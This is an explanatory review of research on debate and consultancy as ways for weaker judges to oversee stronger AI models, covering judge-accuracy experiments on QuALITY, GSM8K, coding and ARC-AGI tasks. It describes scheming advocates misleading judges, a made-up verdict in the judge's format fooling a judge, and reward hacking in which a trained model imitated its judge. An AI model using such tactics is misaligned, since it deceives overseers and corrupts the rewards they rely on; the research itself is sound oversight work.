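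Akbir Khan, lead author on the 2024 persuasiveness experiments, objected that t and f are not fixed properties of the arguments. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who heard only one might accept it, whichever it was. In a debate, the non-expert would have to compare the two. Truth might therefore be more convincing than falsehood in debate but not in consultancy. If so, open consultancy would let a scheming model mislead the judge at every opportunity. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very smart AIs, but he considered it an open empirical question when this would start to matter, and for which tasks.

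The 2023 experimenter who defended even odds in the same discussion pointed out that debaters can choose their answers too. A model trained through debate would learn to pick the answer it expected to win with and defend it against the next most promising one. On this view, it is fair to compare open consultancy with open debate.

### The open results from Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues made that comparison without running any new sessions. They already had two consultancies for every question, one for each answer, and kept the one in which the consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had been assigned the same answer it gave when asked directly. On extractive tasks, the model had read the text before answering. In the debates, they labelled the debater defending the model's own answer the protagonist.

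The model's own answer was correct on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of image questions.

The researchers reused the transcripts and changed only the labels, so accuracy in open debate is essentially the same as in ordinary debate. The judges also could not know that a consultant was defending the model's preferred answer. Nobody had trained the model to choose convincing answers, so these results do not test Roger's main prediction.

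On every type of task, judges sided with the consultant at least as often as with the protagonist. On extractive tasks, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. The weaker judges were also more accurate in open consultancy on closed tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro was about equally accurate in both settings on closed tasks and on the image task.

Kenton and colleagues first published lower accuracies for open consultancy. Roger commented that weak judges would apparently have done better by trusting the consultant, which led the researchers to check their code and find that they had selected consultancies by the judge's answer instead of the consultant's. After they corrected this, weak judges scored about as well in open consultancy as Gemini 1.5 Pro did by itself, which is what the formula predicts for judges who nearly always defer.

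Open debate looks better when the questions are split by whether the model chose correctly. Judges were much more likely to reject the model's wrong answers in open debate than in open consultancy, though they were also somewhat less likely to accept its right ones. Kenton and colleagues report that judges found the consultant equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. That makes a and b in the formula about equal, so the judge's verdict in open consultancy gave almost no evidence of whether the model was right.

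These accuracies also appear only in charts. There were only about 46 wrong choices on extractive questions, 102 on closed questions and 37 on questions with images, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain, especially for images.

The wrong choices were also honest mistakes. In open debate, another copy of the same model exposed them while defending an answer the model had rejected. Roger was not surprised that open consultancy failed on these questions. He sees it as a way to find out what a model believes, not to catch errors in its beliefs.

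Judges accepted wrong answers more often when the advocate chose them, as in open consultancy, than when a coin toss assigned them. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the questions Gemini 1.5 Pro gets wrong are harder than average, while a coin toss also assigns wrong answers to easy questions.

### Why accuracy and error-catching give different rankings

The table shows how a hypothetical judge's accuracy changes with the advocate's own accuracy. The judge accepts 95% of correct choices and 90% of wrong ones in open consultancy, and 88% of correct choices and 55% of wrong ones in open debate. These rates are invented and held constant throughout the table.

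| Advocate chooses correctly | Always accept | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 84% | 81% | 81% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 53% | 67% |

With debate, the judge catches 35 more of every 100 wrong choices but rejects 7 more of every 100 correct ones. When the advocate is right 84% of the time, correct choices outnumber wrong ones by about five to one, so the gain and the loss cancel out. On harder questions, the advocate is wrong more often, so debate produces a net gain.

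Accuracy is the right measure for someone who wants to use a model's answers today. But in the top row, that person would do best by accepting every answer.

If the judge's verdict is a training reward, the difference between a and b matters more. Suppose that the model earns one point whenever the judge accepts its answer. In open consultancy, it earns an average of 0.95 points for a correct choice and 0.90 for a wrong one, so being right adds little to its reward. In open debate, the averages are 0.88 and 0.55. Training could also change c, since rewarding right and wrong answers almost equally does little to keep the model accurate. Kenton and colleagues warn that training through consultancy with a weak judge could amplify the model's mistakes, and they see less of this risk in open debate.

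The open results measure this incentive imperfectly because a comes from questions the model got right and b from harder ones it got wrong, while a model in training chooses between two answers to the same question. To find out which choice would earn more reward, researchers have to have the model argue each side of every question, as they do in ordinary consultancy.

### Measuring how much truth pays

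Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues base their benchmark on this comparison. Their measure, the agent score difference (ASD), is how much more an advocate would earn by arguing for the true answer than by arguing for the false one. In its simplest form,

ASD = log(p_T) − log(p_F),

where p_T is the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing an advocate defend it, and p_F is the probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing an advocate defend that. If the judge believes a truthful advocate with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29.

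The experiment used squared errors instead of logarithms, because logarithmic scores can become infinite. Its formula simplifies to 2(p_T − p_F), which equals 2 if the judge is always certain of the truth and 0 if the advocate does as well by lying as by telling the truth.

The researchers tested 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The advocates were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. They varied the number of turns, whether debaters wrote at the same time, and whether the judge or the consultant spoke first.

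| Procedure | ASD | Implied average probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |
| Direct answering | 1.24 | 81% |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |

The last column converts each ASD into ½ + ASD/4, the average probability that the judge would answer correctly if advocates defended each side equally often. By this measure, debate was at least 25 percentage points better than consultancy but only 3 to 5 points better than direct answering.

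The conversion also shows that the new measure is closer to the old one than it first appears. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues criticise earlier experiments for comparing debate with consultancy by judge accuracy under random assignment. But the squared-error ASD always ranks procedures in the same order as the average probability in the last column, which also assumes random assignment. The new measure does change how a score is interpreted. A score of 58% for consultancy shows how little a typical AI adviser would gain from telling the truth, but it is a poor estimate of how accurate a judge would be with that adviser.

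In an experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, a judge who read one argument and asked no questions did as well as one answering directly, while a judge who could question the consultant did much worse. The researchers conclude that the exchange makes judges easier to manipulate. However, when Kenton and colleagues cut consultancy to a single round, so the judge could not ask questions, accuracy did not change significantly. Sudhir's team also told consultants that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that it didn't matter whether their answer was correct, but gave single-argument advocates the debaters' instructions, which mentioned an opponent. Either the questioning or the instructions could explain the low consultancy scores, and the team calls its experiment small and demonstrative.

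The benchmark also includes a simple model of how an advocate would choose a side if it could. The advocate picks the true answer with probability

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−ASD/β)),

where β determines how strongly rewards affect the choice. If β is very large, the advocate in effect tosses a coin. If β is close to zero, it always picks the side that pays more. With β set to 1, as in the published results, an ASD of 0.35 gives c = 59% and an ASD of 1.4 gives c = 80%. These percentages are only illustrations, because β is an assumption, but they show how an advocate's honesty could depend on the procedure used to judge it.

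### The case for random assignment

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues do not think letting current models choose their answer solves the problem either. In a quick test on GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer more than 90% of the time. An experiment with such an advocate would reveal little about a deceptive future model.

Random assignment lets researchers study an advocate that is trying to mislead the judge without waiting for a model that does so unprompted. If an advocate always chose the wrong answer, c would be zero and judge accuracy would be 1 − b. Ordinary consultancy measures this accuracy directly in the half of its sessions where the consultant argues for the wrong answer.

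Assigning answers by coin toss may still underestimate the danger, because it spreads wrong answers evenly across questions, while a scheming model could lie only when the judge was likely to believe it. Experiments with assigned answers also assume that a model told to deceive behaves much like one that deceives without being told to. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark makes this assumption.

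In the discussion below his post, Roger accepted ordinary consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for researchers trying to make debate work. He still thought debate should have to beat the best alternative when the question is how best to use an untrusted expert. Researchers can serve both purposes by reporting a and b separately, which lets readers estimate the judge's accuracy for an advocate of any reliability.

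Settling Roger's disagreement with Khan, however, would require training the advocate. In a comment on the DeepMind results, Roger said he most wanted to see someone train a consultant to be as convincing as possible while letting it choose its own side. The consultant might learn to defend what it believes, or to defend wrong answers whenever they are easier to argue for.

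## Trained debaters and the double-consultancy test

Best-of-N sampling, the usual stand-in for training, can only select from arguments that a model already tends to write. A model rewarded over thousands of arguments for convincing the judge can develop new habits. It might learn to find the decisive quote, or to state anything with enough confidence that the judge believes it. We can't determine which habit training would produce from experiments that only use prompting.

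Radhakrishnan trained debaters at Anthropic in 2023 but did not compare debate with consultancy. A year later, Arnesen, Rein and Michael at New York University trained both debaters and consultants. Their judge became more accurate as the debaters improved, but not as the consultants did. Most of debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when the judge could read one consultant's case for each answer.

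### Debaters trained at Anthropic

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) had versions of Claude 2 argue about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with each other and lost coherence over several rounds.

The judge gave each answer a numerical score. The winning debater's reward was the difference between the two scores, and the loser's was its negative. Meanwhile, the judge learned from the correct answers to 1,586 questions. A "blind" judge, which saw no arguments, trained on the same questions. Radhakrishnan tested both judges on 500 other questions.

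| Training steps | Judge with debate | Blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

Each debate figure averages over debaters of all strengths, so the rise from 73.1% to 77.7% reflects a better judge rather than better debaters. The debaters did get better at winning, and best-of-N sampling improved them further. But Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the debaters' Elo ratings and the judge's accuracy, and suspected that models of the time were not capable enough to show one.

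### Training debaters and consultants the same way

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael started with a version of Meta's small Llama 3 8B model that could read a whole story. They first trained it to imitate speeches from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. They then trained one copy to win debates and another to succeed as a consultant.

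The questions came from QuALITY-HARD, and each paired the correct answer with the most tempting wrong one. Both debaters wrote their opening speeches at the same time, then read each other's and wrote a second speech. Consultants also gave two speeches, but the judge could not question them.

The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on about 1,600 transcripts to reproduce the verdicts and confidence of human judges. Without this training, the model sided with consultants 72% of the time, even before the consultants had been trained to persuade it. In preliminary tests, its error rate also rose by 10 points when the dishonest side ended its speech with a made-up verdict in the judge's own format. Training on the transcripts removed that weakness.

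To generate training data, the model debated a copy of itself. On each turn, the speaking side wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate split in two. Two turns produced four finished debates. A speech's score was the judge's final confidence in the answer it argued for. For an opening speech, this was averaged over the two debates that followed from it.

The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and makes the better one in each pair more likely, without letting the model drift too far from where it started. Standard DPO uses only the fact that one response is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If two speeches have scores r₁ and r₂, the model learns to prefer the first with probability

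1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r₁ − r₂))),

where γ was 7 for debaters. A lead of 10 percentage points in the judge's confidence therefore gives a preference of about 67%, and a lead of 50 points gives about 97%.

Consultants were trained in the same way, with γ set to 10. Their score was the judge's confidence based on their speeches alone. Neither debaters nor consultants were rewarded for being right. The judge stayed fixed and was never trained on their speeches.

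### Accuracy rose only with debate

Training made both kinds of advocate more persuasive. The debaters' win rate against other versions of the model rose from 31% to 67%. The judge accepted the consultant's answer 36% of the time at the start of training and about half the time at the end.

On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate speeches (p < 10⁻⁶). Judge accuracy showed no clear trend with consultants. The gain with debaters amounts to about 17 questions, so such a small p-value probably depends on having several debates per question. It is weaker evidence of how the gain would carry over to new stories.

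The more persuasive consultants that Khan and colleagues tested lowered accuracy partly because they won most of the time. The trained consultants never won much more than half the time, so their win rate alone doesn't rule out that they became more convincing only when they were right. But if accuracy stayed near its average of 68%, the accuracy formula implies that the judge's acceptance rate rose from 54% to 68% for correct answers and from 18% to 32% for wrong ones. Training would then have made both more convincing by the same amount, 14 percentage points.

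Debaters and consultants also learned to quote the story differently. Fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from it than they had at the start of training. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this drop was barely statistically significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first.

Arnesen and colleagues then showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that some of what they had learned worked only on the judge they trained against.

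### Three versions of consultancy

A judge in a debate hears both sides, can compare them directly, and can read each side's reply to the other. Ordinary consultancy offers none of these, so comparing it with debate can't show which of them helps. Arnesen and colleagues therefore added two intermediate versions.

*Single consultancy* is their name for the ordinary kind.

In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge hears a consultant for each answer in separate sessions, and the researchers average the results. Suppose the judge is 80% sure of the correct answer after hearing the case for it, and 65% sure of the wrong answer after hearing the case for that. In single consultancy, this judge would believe either consultant and so be right half the time. Averaging the two sessions gives the correct answer a probability of ½(0.80 + 0.35) = 57.5%, so the combined verdict is right. Averaging corrects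 for a judge who is generally too trusting or too suspicious.

In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both cases together and gives one verdict. Neither consultant has seen the other's arguments.

| Procedure | Judge accuracy | Gain over the row above | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | | |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 4 points | Hearing a case for each answer |
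| Double consultancy | 75% | 3 points | Comparing the cases side by side |
| Debate | 77% | 2 points | Rebuttal, and training against an opponent |

Averaged over all stages of training, debate was 9 points better than single consultancy, but 7 of those points did not depend on contact between the advocates. Someone who already has a model that can argue for either answer could get most of the benefit by asking it to argue for each one separately.

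The experiment had no direct-answering condition, so it can't show how much any of these procedures improved on the judge's own guess.

### What rebuttal contributed

Even the last two points may have little to do with rebuttal. Unlike double consultants, debaters can answer each other, and their training rewards them for beating an opponent. To separate these two differences, Arnesen and colleagues trained another set of models to give only one speech. A one-speech debate contains no replies, so the judge sees the same format as in double consultancy.

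The judge was as accurate with one speech per side as with two, so the replies apparently did not improve accuracy. But training against an opponent seemed to help. Debaters and consultants started equal in the one-speech format. In the second half of training, every version of the debater led to more accurate verdicts than every version of the consultant, although the difference from the final consultant was not significant.

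Arnesen and colleagues suggest that having an opponent makes persuasion without evidence less rewarding. A consultant can repeat an unsupported claim and still convince a judge who hears nothing else. In a debate, the judge also hears an opponent who may have better evidence. When an advocate learns a trick that works equally well for right and wrong answers, the judge does not become more accurate.

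The debaters did write things that looked like rebuttals. In one debate about whether a family was travelling as missionaries to colonise new planets or to make money, one side quoted the grandfather boasting about a hundred million dollars. The other replied that this was a personal grievance, not the family's purpose, and pointed to a relative's plan to build a community. Such replies may have been too weak to change the verdict, or the judge may have made poor use of them. The experiment doesn't show which, and an 8-billion-parameter model is a poor test of how well a more capable one could refute an argument.

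The results also look different on harder questions. Before training the debater to win, the researchers asked it which answer it would rather defend. They called a question easy if the debater chose the correct answer, which it did 66% of the time, and hard if it didn't.

| Judge accuracy | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
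| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Debate minus double consultancy | 0.3 points | 3.7 points |

Nearly all of debate's advantage over double consultancy came from questions that the model would have got wrong. If this result is reliable, contact with an opponent matters most on the questions where a supervisor most needs help. But there were only about 147 such questions, and the researchers did not report a test of whether debate's advantage was larger on them than on the rest.

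### The preliminary results

The same team had reached a less favourable conclusion in a preliminary version of the experiment. They built 16 debaters from Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B, two older open models. The debaters differed in their underlying model, their training speeches, and the number of drafts in best-of-N sampling. Only one of the four trained models had gone through DPO. Each debater gave a single speech.

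The judge was more accurate with stronger debaters, as Khan and colleagues had found. But double consultancy produced nearly the same upward trend, and the judge's overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two protocols (p = 0.38). A researcher who had run only debate and single consultancy might have attributed the trend to debate. The team hoped that a second speech would reveal a benefit from interaction.

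When the researchers added an extra speech, the trend did differ between debate and double consultancy, but the speech was probably not the reason, since one-speech debates did just as well. A more likely explanation is the source of the differences in the advocates' skill. In the preliminary version, many of the stronger debaters were simply better models, which may understand the story better and so help the judge in either procedure. In the later version, every advocate came from the same model and differed only in how long it had trained to win. The later version also used a newer model and a modified form of DPO, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

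### Letting a trained advocate choose its answer

Training experiments from 2026 use a different baseline. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. In the baseline, the model writes a solution and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges it eight times. The share of favourable verdicts is the first model's reward. Nobody assigns that model an answer, so this is close to the trained open consultancy that Roger wanted to see, although the model writes only a solution and the judge asks no questions.

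The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward continued to rise. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits its judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions included comments that imitated the judge.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that read the solution and received a higher reward when the judge rejected it. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with the correct answers as the reward reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. These figures measure the accuracy of the trained model's own answers, so they can't be compared with the 77% for debate on QuALITY, which measures the accuracy of the judge's verdicts.

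The result counts against Roger's hope that an advocate free to choose its answer would learn to defend the truth, at least with this judge. But adding a critic was not enough by itself. In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, and the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which used easier problems, accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Carro and colleagues also call preventing such exploitation an open challenge.

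Training the judge may reduce the need for an opponent. In an updated version of the 2018 pixel game, an advocate names what a picture shows and reveals four of its 36 squares. In debate, an opponent chooses two of the four. When the judge had trained only on random squares, advocates in consultancy named the right answer less often as they searched harder for convincing squares. Their accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images, while in debate it never fell by more than 4. Once the judge had trained on squares that advocates chose, debate had no meaningful advantage. The advocates could only reveal squares, though, so this is weak evidence about verbal argument.

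Rebuttal's best result so far also comes from the 2026 mathematics experiment. With the usual judge, letting the model answer the critic did not help. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Accuracy was then highest when the model could reply, lower with only a critic, and lowest with neither. The reply nearly made up for the weaker judge, even though the model filled it with capital letters and accusations against the critic.

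Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals without training, but left open whether rebuttals help during training. The mathematics result suggests that they can help when the judge is too weak to check the solution alone. This does not conflict with the QuALITY result, because the judge there was a much more capable model than the debaters and lacked only the story.

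## Mathematics, code and logic with nothing hidden from the judge

Since Kenton and colleagues tested debate on closed tasks in 2024, other experiments with nothing hidden from the judge have covered school mathematics, programming, grid puzzles and expert-level science. Debate made judges less accurate than consultancy did in some of these experiments and about 11 percentage points more accurate in others.

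### School mathematics with seven debaters

*Inference-only debate experiments using math problems* (2024) describes a small follow-up to the DeepMind study. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems that Kenton and colleagues had also used. The researchers generated 100 wrong answers with supporting proofs, so the judge had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one.

Seven models served as debaters: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B, and the 13B and 7B versions of Llama 2. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. Each judged single-turn debates and consultancies, and also answered the questions without assistance.

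Judges were only slightly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and debate did not consistently beat direct answering. The post shows the accuracies in charts, so the direction of each difference is more certain than its size. Both findings match what Kenton and colleagues found on closed tasks. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues later measured a much larger advantage for debate over consultancy on the same dataset, but they had told their consultants that convincing the judge was the only goal.

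The researchers also had every debater face every other and computed Elo ratings. More persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate. The rankings look odd for a test of mathematics, since GPT-4o came no higher than fifth of seven with any judge, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, came first with two of the four judges. A debater that concedes when it has to defend a wrong answer loses those debates, which may explain part of GPT-4o's low rating.

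The post suggests another explanation, that judges favour debaters similar to themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with itself, and Llama 2 7B with a larger Llama model. But GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B each ranked their own model fifth, so the evidence is mixed.

### Two proposers who can both be wrong

In the mathematics experiment, one of the two answers was always right, but a supervisor outside an experiment can't count on that. In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (2026), Elasky and Nakasako therefore let the advocates write their own solutions and let the judge accept or reject each one.

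The experiments paired GPT-5-mini as the advocate with GPT-5-nano as the judge, and Qwen3-8B as the advocate with Qwen3-4B as the judge. The code tasks came from BigCodeBench+, a cleaned-up collection of Python exercises in which automatic tests decide whether a program is correct. The logic tasks came from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the grid that completes a new pair.

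In one kind of debate, two proposers each wrote a solution and argued about both. In the other, a single proposer defended a solution against a critic. Each kind had a matching consultancy, in which the advocates never interacted, and a version without arguments, in which the judge saw only the solutions.

Elasky and Nakasako compared debate with consultancy in 16 conditions: two tasks, two pairs of models, two kinds of debate, and speeches either taken from a single draft or chosen from four. Debate did worse in 11 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. On the code tasks, judges who saw the solutions without any arguments were significantly more accurate than judges of either kind of debate. On the logic tasks, judges who saw only the solutions were as accurate as those using the best of the other procedures. The arguments therefore added no measurable benefit, and any improvement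 over direct answering came from showing the judge a stronger model's solution.

The largest losses in accuracy came when both solutions were wrong. With two GPT-5-mini proposers on the code tasks, the judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% with consultancy and 90% with debate. When both proposers were wrong, its verdicts were correct 62% of the time with consultancy and 11% with debate. These cases made up at most 18% of the rounds, because both proposers were right in the other 82%.

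Elasky and Nakasako's explanation is that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right, while two separate consultants leave the judge more sceptical. Across all questions, not just those where both solutions were wrong, hearing two consultants changed 4.6% of the verdicts the judge gave without arguments. Debate changed 21%, and 76% of those changes made the verdict worse. Even if all the remaining changes were improvements, debate lowered the judge's accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

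Debate beat consultancy only on the logic tasks with one proposer and GPT-5 models. With one draft per speech, judges were right 72.6% of the time in debate and 78.0% in consultancy. When each advocate used the best of four drafts, debate rose to 80.1% and consultancy fell to 75.0%. Choosing the best draft also favoured debate over consultancy for the Qwen models on this task, but not on the easier code tasks. More persuasive advocacy helped the judge only when an opponent argued against it, as in the experiments by Khan and colleagues.

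### A critic who is free to agree

Three months later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky and colleagues, reported better results for debate. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic, a second copy of the same model, decides whether to agree with it. Both argue for their positions over two rounds, and the judge then decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

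The code tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems from the CodeContests+ dataset, and the logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. The table gives judge accuracy, calculated from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues report. "Solution only" means the judge sees the proposer's solution but no arguments.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
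|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 75.8% | 80.8% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 78.3% | 80.5% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 83.3% | 81.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.6% |

For the first three pairings, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 11 points and the solution-only judge by 10 to 18. For the other two, debate differed little from either.

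Direct-answering scores are not comparable with these figures. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone, but checking someone else's grid is much easier than solving the puzzle. The solution-only column is therefore the fairest measure of how well the judge does without hearing any arguments.

Debate's main advantage over consultancy was that judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. The Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted about 95% of correct solutions in both procedures, but it accepted 61% of wrong ones with consultancy and only 33% with debate. Acceptance of wrong solutions also fell from 49% to 22% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 70% to 47% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 rejected about a third of correct solutions when it saw only the solution, but accepted nearly all of them with the critic.

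One programming problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes, n, and a given sum of subtree sizes, s. The proposer's program ruled out sums smaller than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample inputs, found no fault and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the sum had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

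Another program gave the right output for every input except n = 0, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic identified that input, but the gpt-oss-20B judge accepted the program with 99% confidence. In its table of checks, the judge had wrongly written that the program contained a special rule for n = 0.

### How far the gain depends on the judge

Debate's lead over consultancy shrank when the judge improved. Elasky and colleagues had Qwen3.5-122B judge its own debates in place of Qwen3.5-35B. They also tried a simpler prompt that didn't tell the judge to be suspicious of the proposer or to check everything independently.

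They report these results as macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives equal weight to performance on correct and wrong solutions.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 |

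Nearly all of the change comes from the consultancy scores, while the debate scores barely change. With both improvements, the remaining difference is not significant. Half of debate's original lead on this pairing came from a prompt that made the judge worse in consultancy, so Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate. With gpt-oss-20B, the simpler prompt lowered scores instead, and debate still brought no significant gain.

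A second consultant was not a substitute for the critic in a preliminary test on the code tasks. Two consultants each wrote and defended a solution without seeing the other's. Adding the second consultant left macro-F1 about the same for the Qwen3.5-35B judge and lowered it from 0.694 to 0.638 for Qwen3-4B. Arnesen and colleagues had found that double consultancy gave most of the benefit of debate, but their two consultants defended opposite answers. Two copies of a model that choose their own answers may well make the same mistake, in which case neither argues against it.

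In June, the team added olympiad-style mathematics to its online write-up, with three of the same pairings.

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

These scores are again macro-F1. In all three rows, consultancy lowered the judge's score compared with showing it the solution alone. Debate raised the score above that baseline only in the first pairing. For gpt-oss, debate left the score unchanged, so its 6-point lead over consultancy came entirely from the drop that consultancy caused.

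In the original version of the write-up, the same researchers argued that mathematics problems marked only on the final answer were a poor test of debate, because the models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. A critic who exposes such a step makes a valid objection but still pushes the judge towards a verdict that counts as wrong.

### Why the February and May results differ

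The critic's freedom to choose a side may not explain the improvement. Participants had already chosen their own positions in February, one of the two kinds of debate already had a single proposer and a critic, and several other things changed at the same time.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code tasks | BigCodeBench+ | CodeContests+ |
| Logic tasks | ARC-AGI | ARC-AGI-2 |
| Judges | GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-4B | Five models, from Qwen3-4B to Claude Opus 4.5 |
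| Debate format | Two proposers, or a proposer and a critic | A proposer and a critic |
| Main measure | Accuracy of verdicts | Macro-F1 |

Dropping the second proposer probably helped debate. Elasky and colleagues explain that two proposers have little reason to engage with each other if the judge marks each solution separately. In February, six of the eight comparisons with two proposers significantly favoured consultancy, and the other two showed no effect. The format with a critic still lost to consultancy in five comparisons, tied in two and won in one, so the second proposer cannot fully explain debate's poor results.

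The choice of judge also affects the results. With Qwen3-4B as judge, debate produced no clear gain in either study, though the debaters differed. Every pairing that benefited from debate in the May study had a more capable judge than Qwen3-4B.

The answer key may also have been wrong. Elasky and colleagues now attribute February's high rate of false acceptances to ambiguous instructions and broken tests. One BigCodeBench exercise asks for a series of dates that includes both the first and the last day. From 1 to 10 January, that is ten dates, but the test expected nine. Both debaters' programs returned ten and the judge accepted them, but the test marked both programs wrong, so the acceptances counted as false.

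Such errors would be concentrated among the cases where both solutions were supposedly wrong, because two capable models seldom both fail an easy exercise. The February researchers had found 171 exercises with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous instructions, and had repaired some of the faults. But the later review flagged problems in 646 of the original 1,140 exercises, so many probably remained.

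This explanation is incomplete. Elasky and colleagues argue that a critic can win by truthfully pointing out that sound code will fail a broken test. That would make judges reject more solutions, but in February they accepted too many. The February post itself blamed credulous judges. Faulty Python tests also cannot explain debate's losses on the grid puzzles. Only eight of the 16 conditions used code, so at least three of debate's 11 losses must have been on those puzzles.

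Better judges, better answer keys and the removal of the second proposer are all plausible causes of the change. Nobody has rerun the February design with the May models and tasks, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### Two objections from a reader

In the comments, Julian Michael, who had led the New York University experiment, questioned the use of F1 scores. A judge in consultancy tends to agree with the consultant, and F1 favours judges who give both verdicts about equally often. He worried that debate might look better for that reason alone.

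For each verdict, "correct" or "wrong", F1 is

2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Suppose that half the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random. One says "correct" half the time and has a macro-F1 of 0.50. The other says "correct" 90% of the time and has a macro-F1 of about 0.40. Both are right 50% of the time, so Michael's concern is justified, although the effect is smaller than in his own example, where the second judge scored 0.18.

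Elasky and colleagues replied that accuracy has the opposite bias in their experiment. The proposers were right more than half the time, so a judge who agreed with everything would score well on accuracy. If the proposers were right 60.8% of the time, that judge would be 60.8% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

They also checked how much of the gain could come from judges saying "correct" less often. For the Qwen3.5-122B pairing on code, judges who guessed at random but said "correct" as often as the real judges would differ by about 1 point of macro-F1, while the real difference was 14 points. They then reported accuracy gains, which remained significant for the same three pairings on code and logic, although the gain for Qwen3.5-122B was about half as large as its macro-F1 gain.

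Their last check used two measures that don't depend on how often the proposer is right. Balanced accuracy is ½(a + 1 − b), where a and b are again the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong answers. This is the accuracy formula for ordinary consultancy. Youden's J is a − b. Debate raised balanced accuracy by 13 to 14 points for the three pairings, so the choice of score does not explain those pairings' gains.

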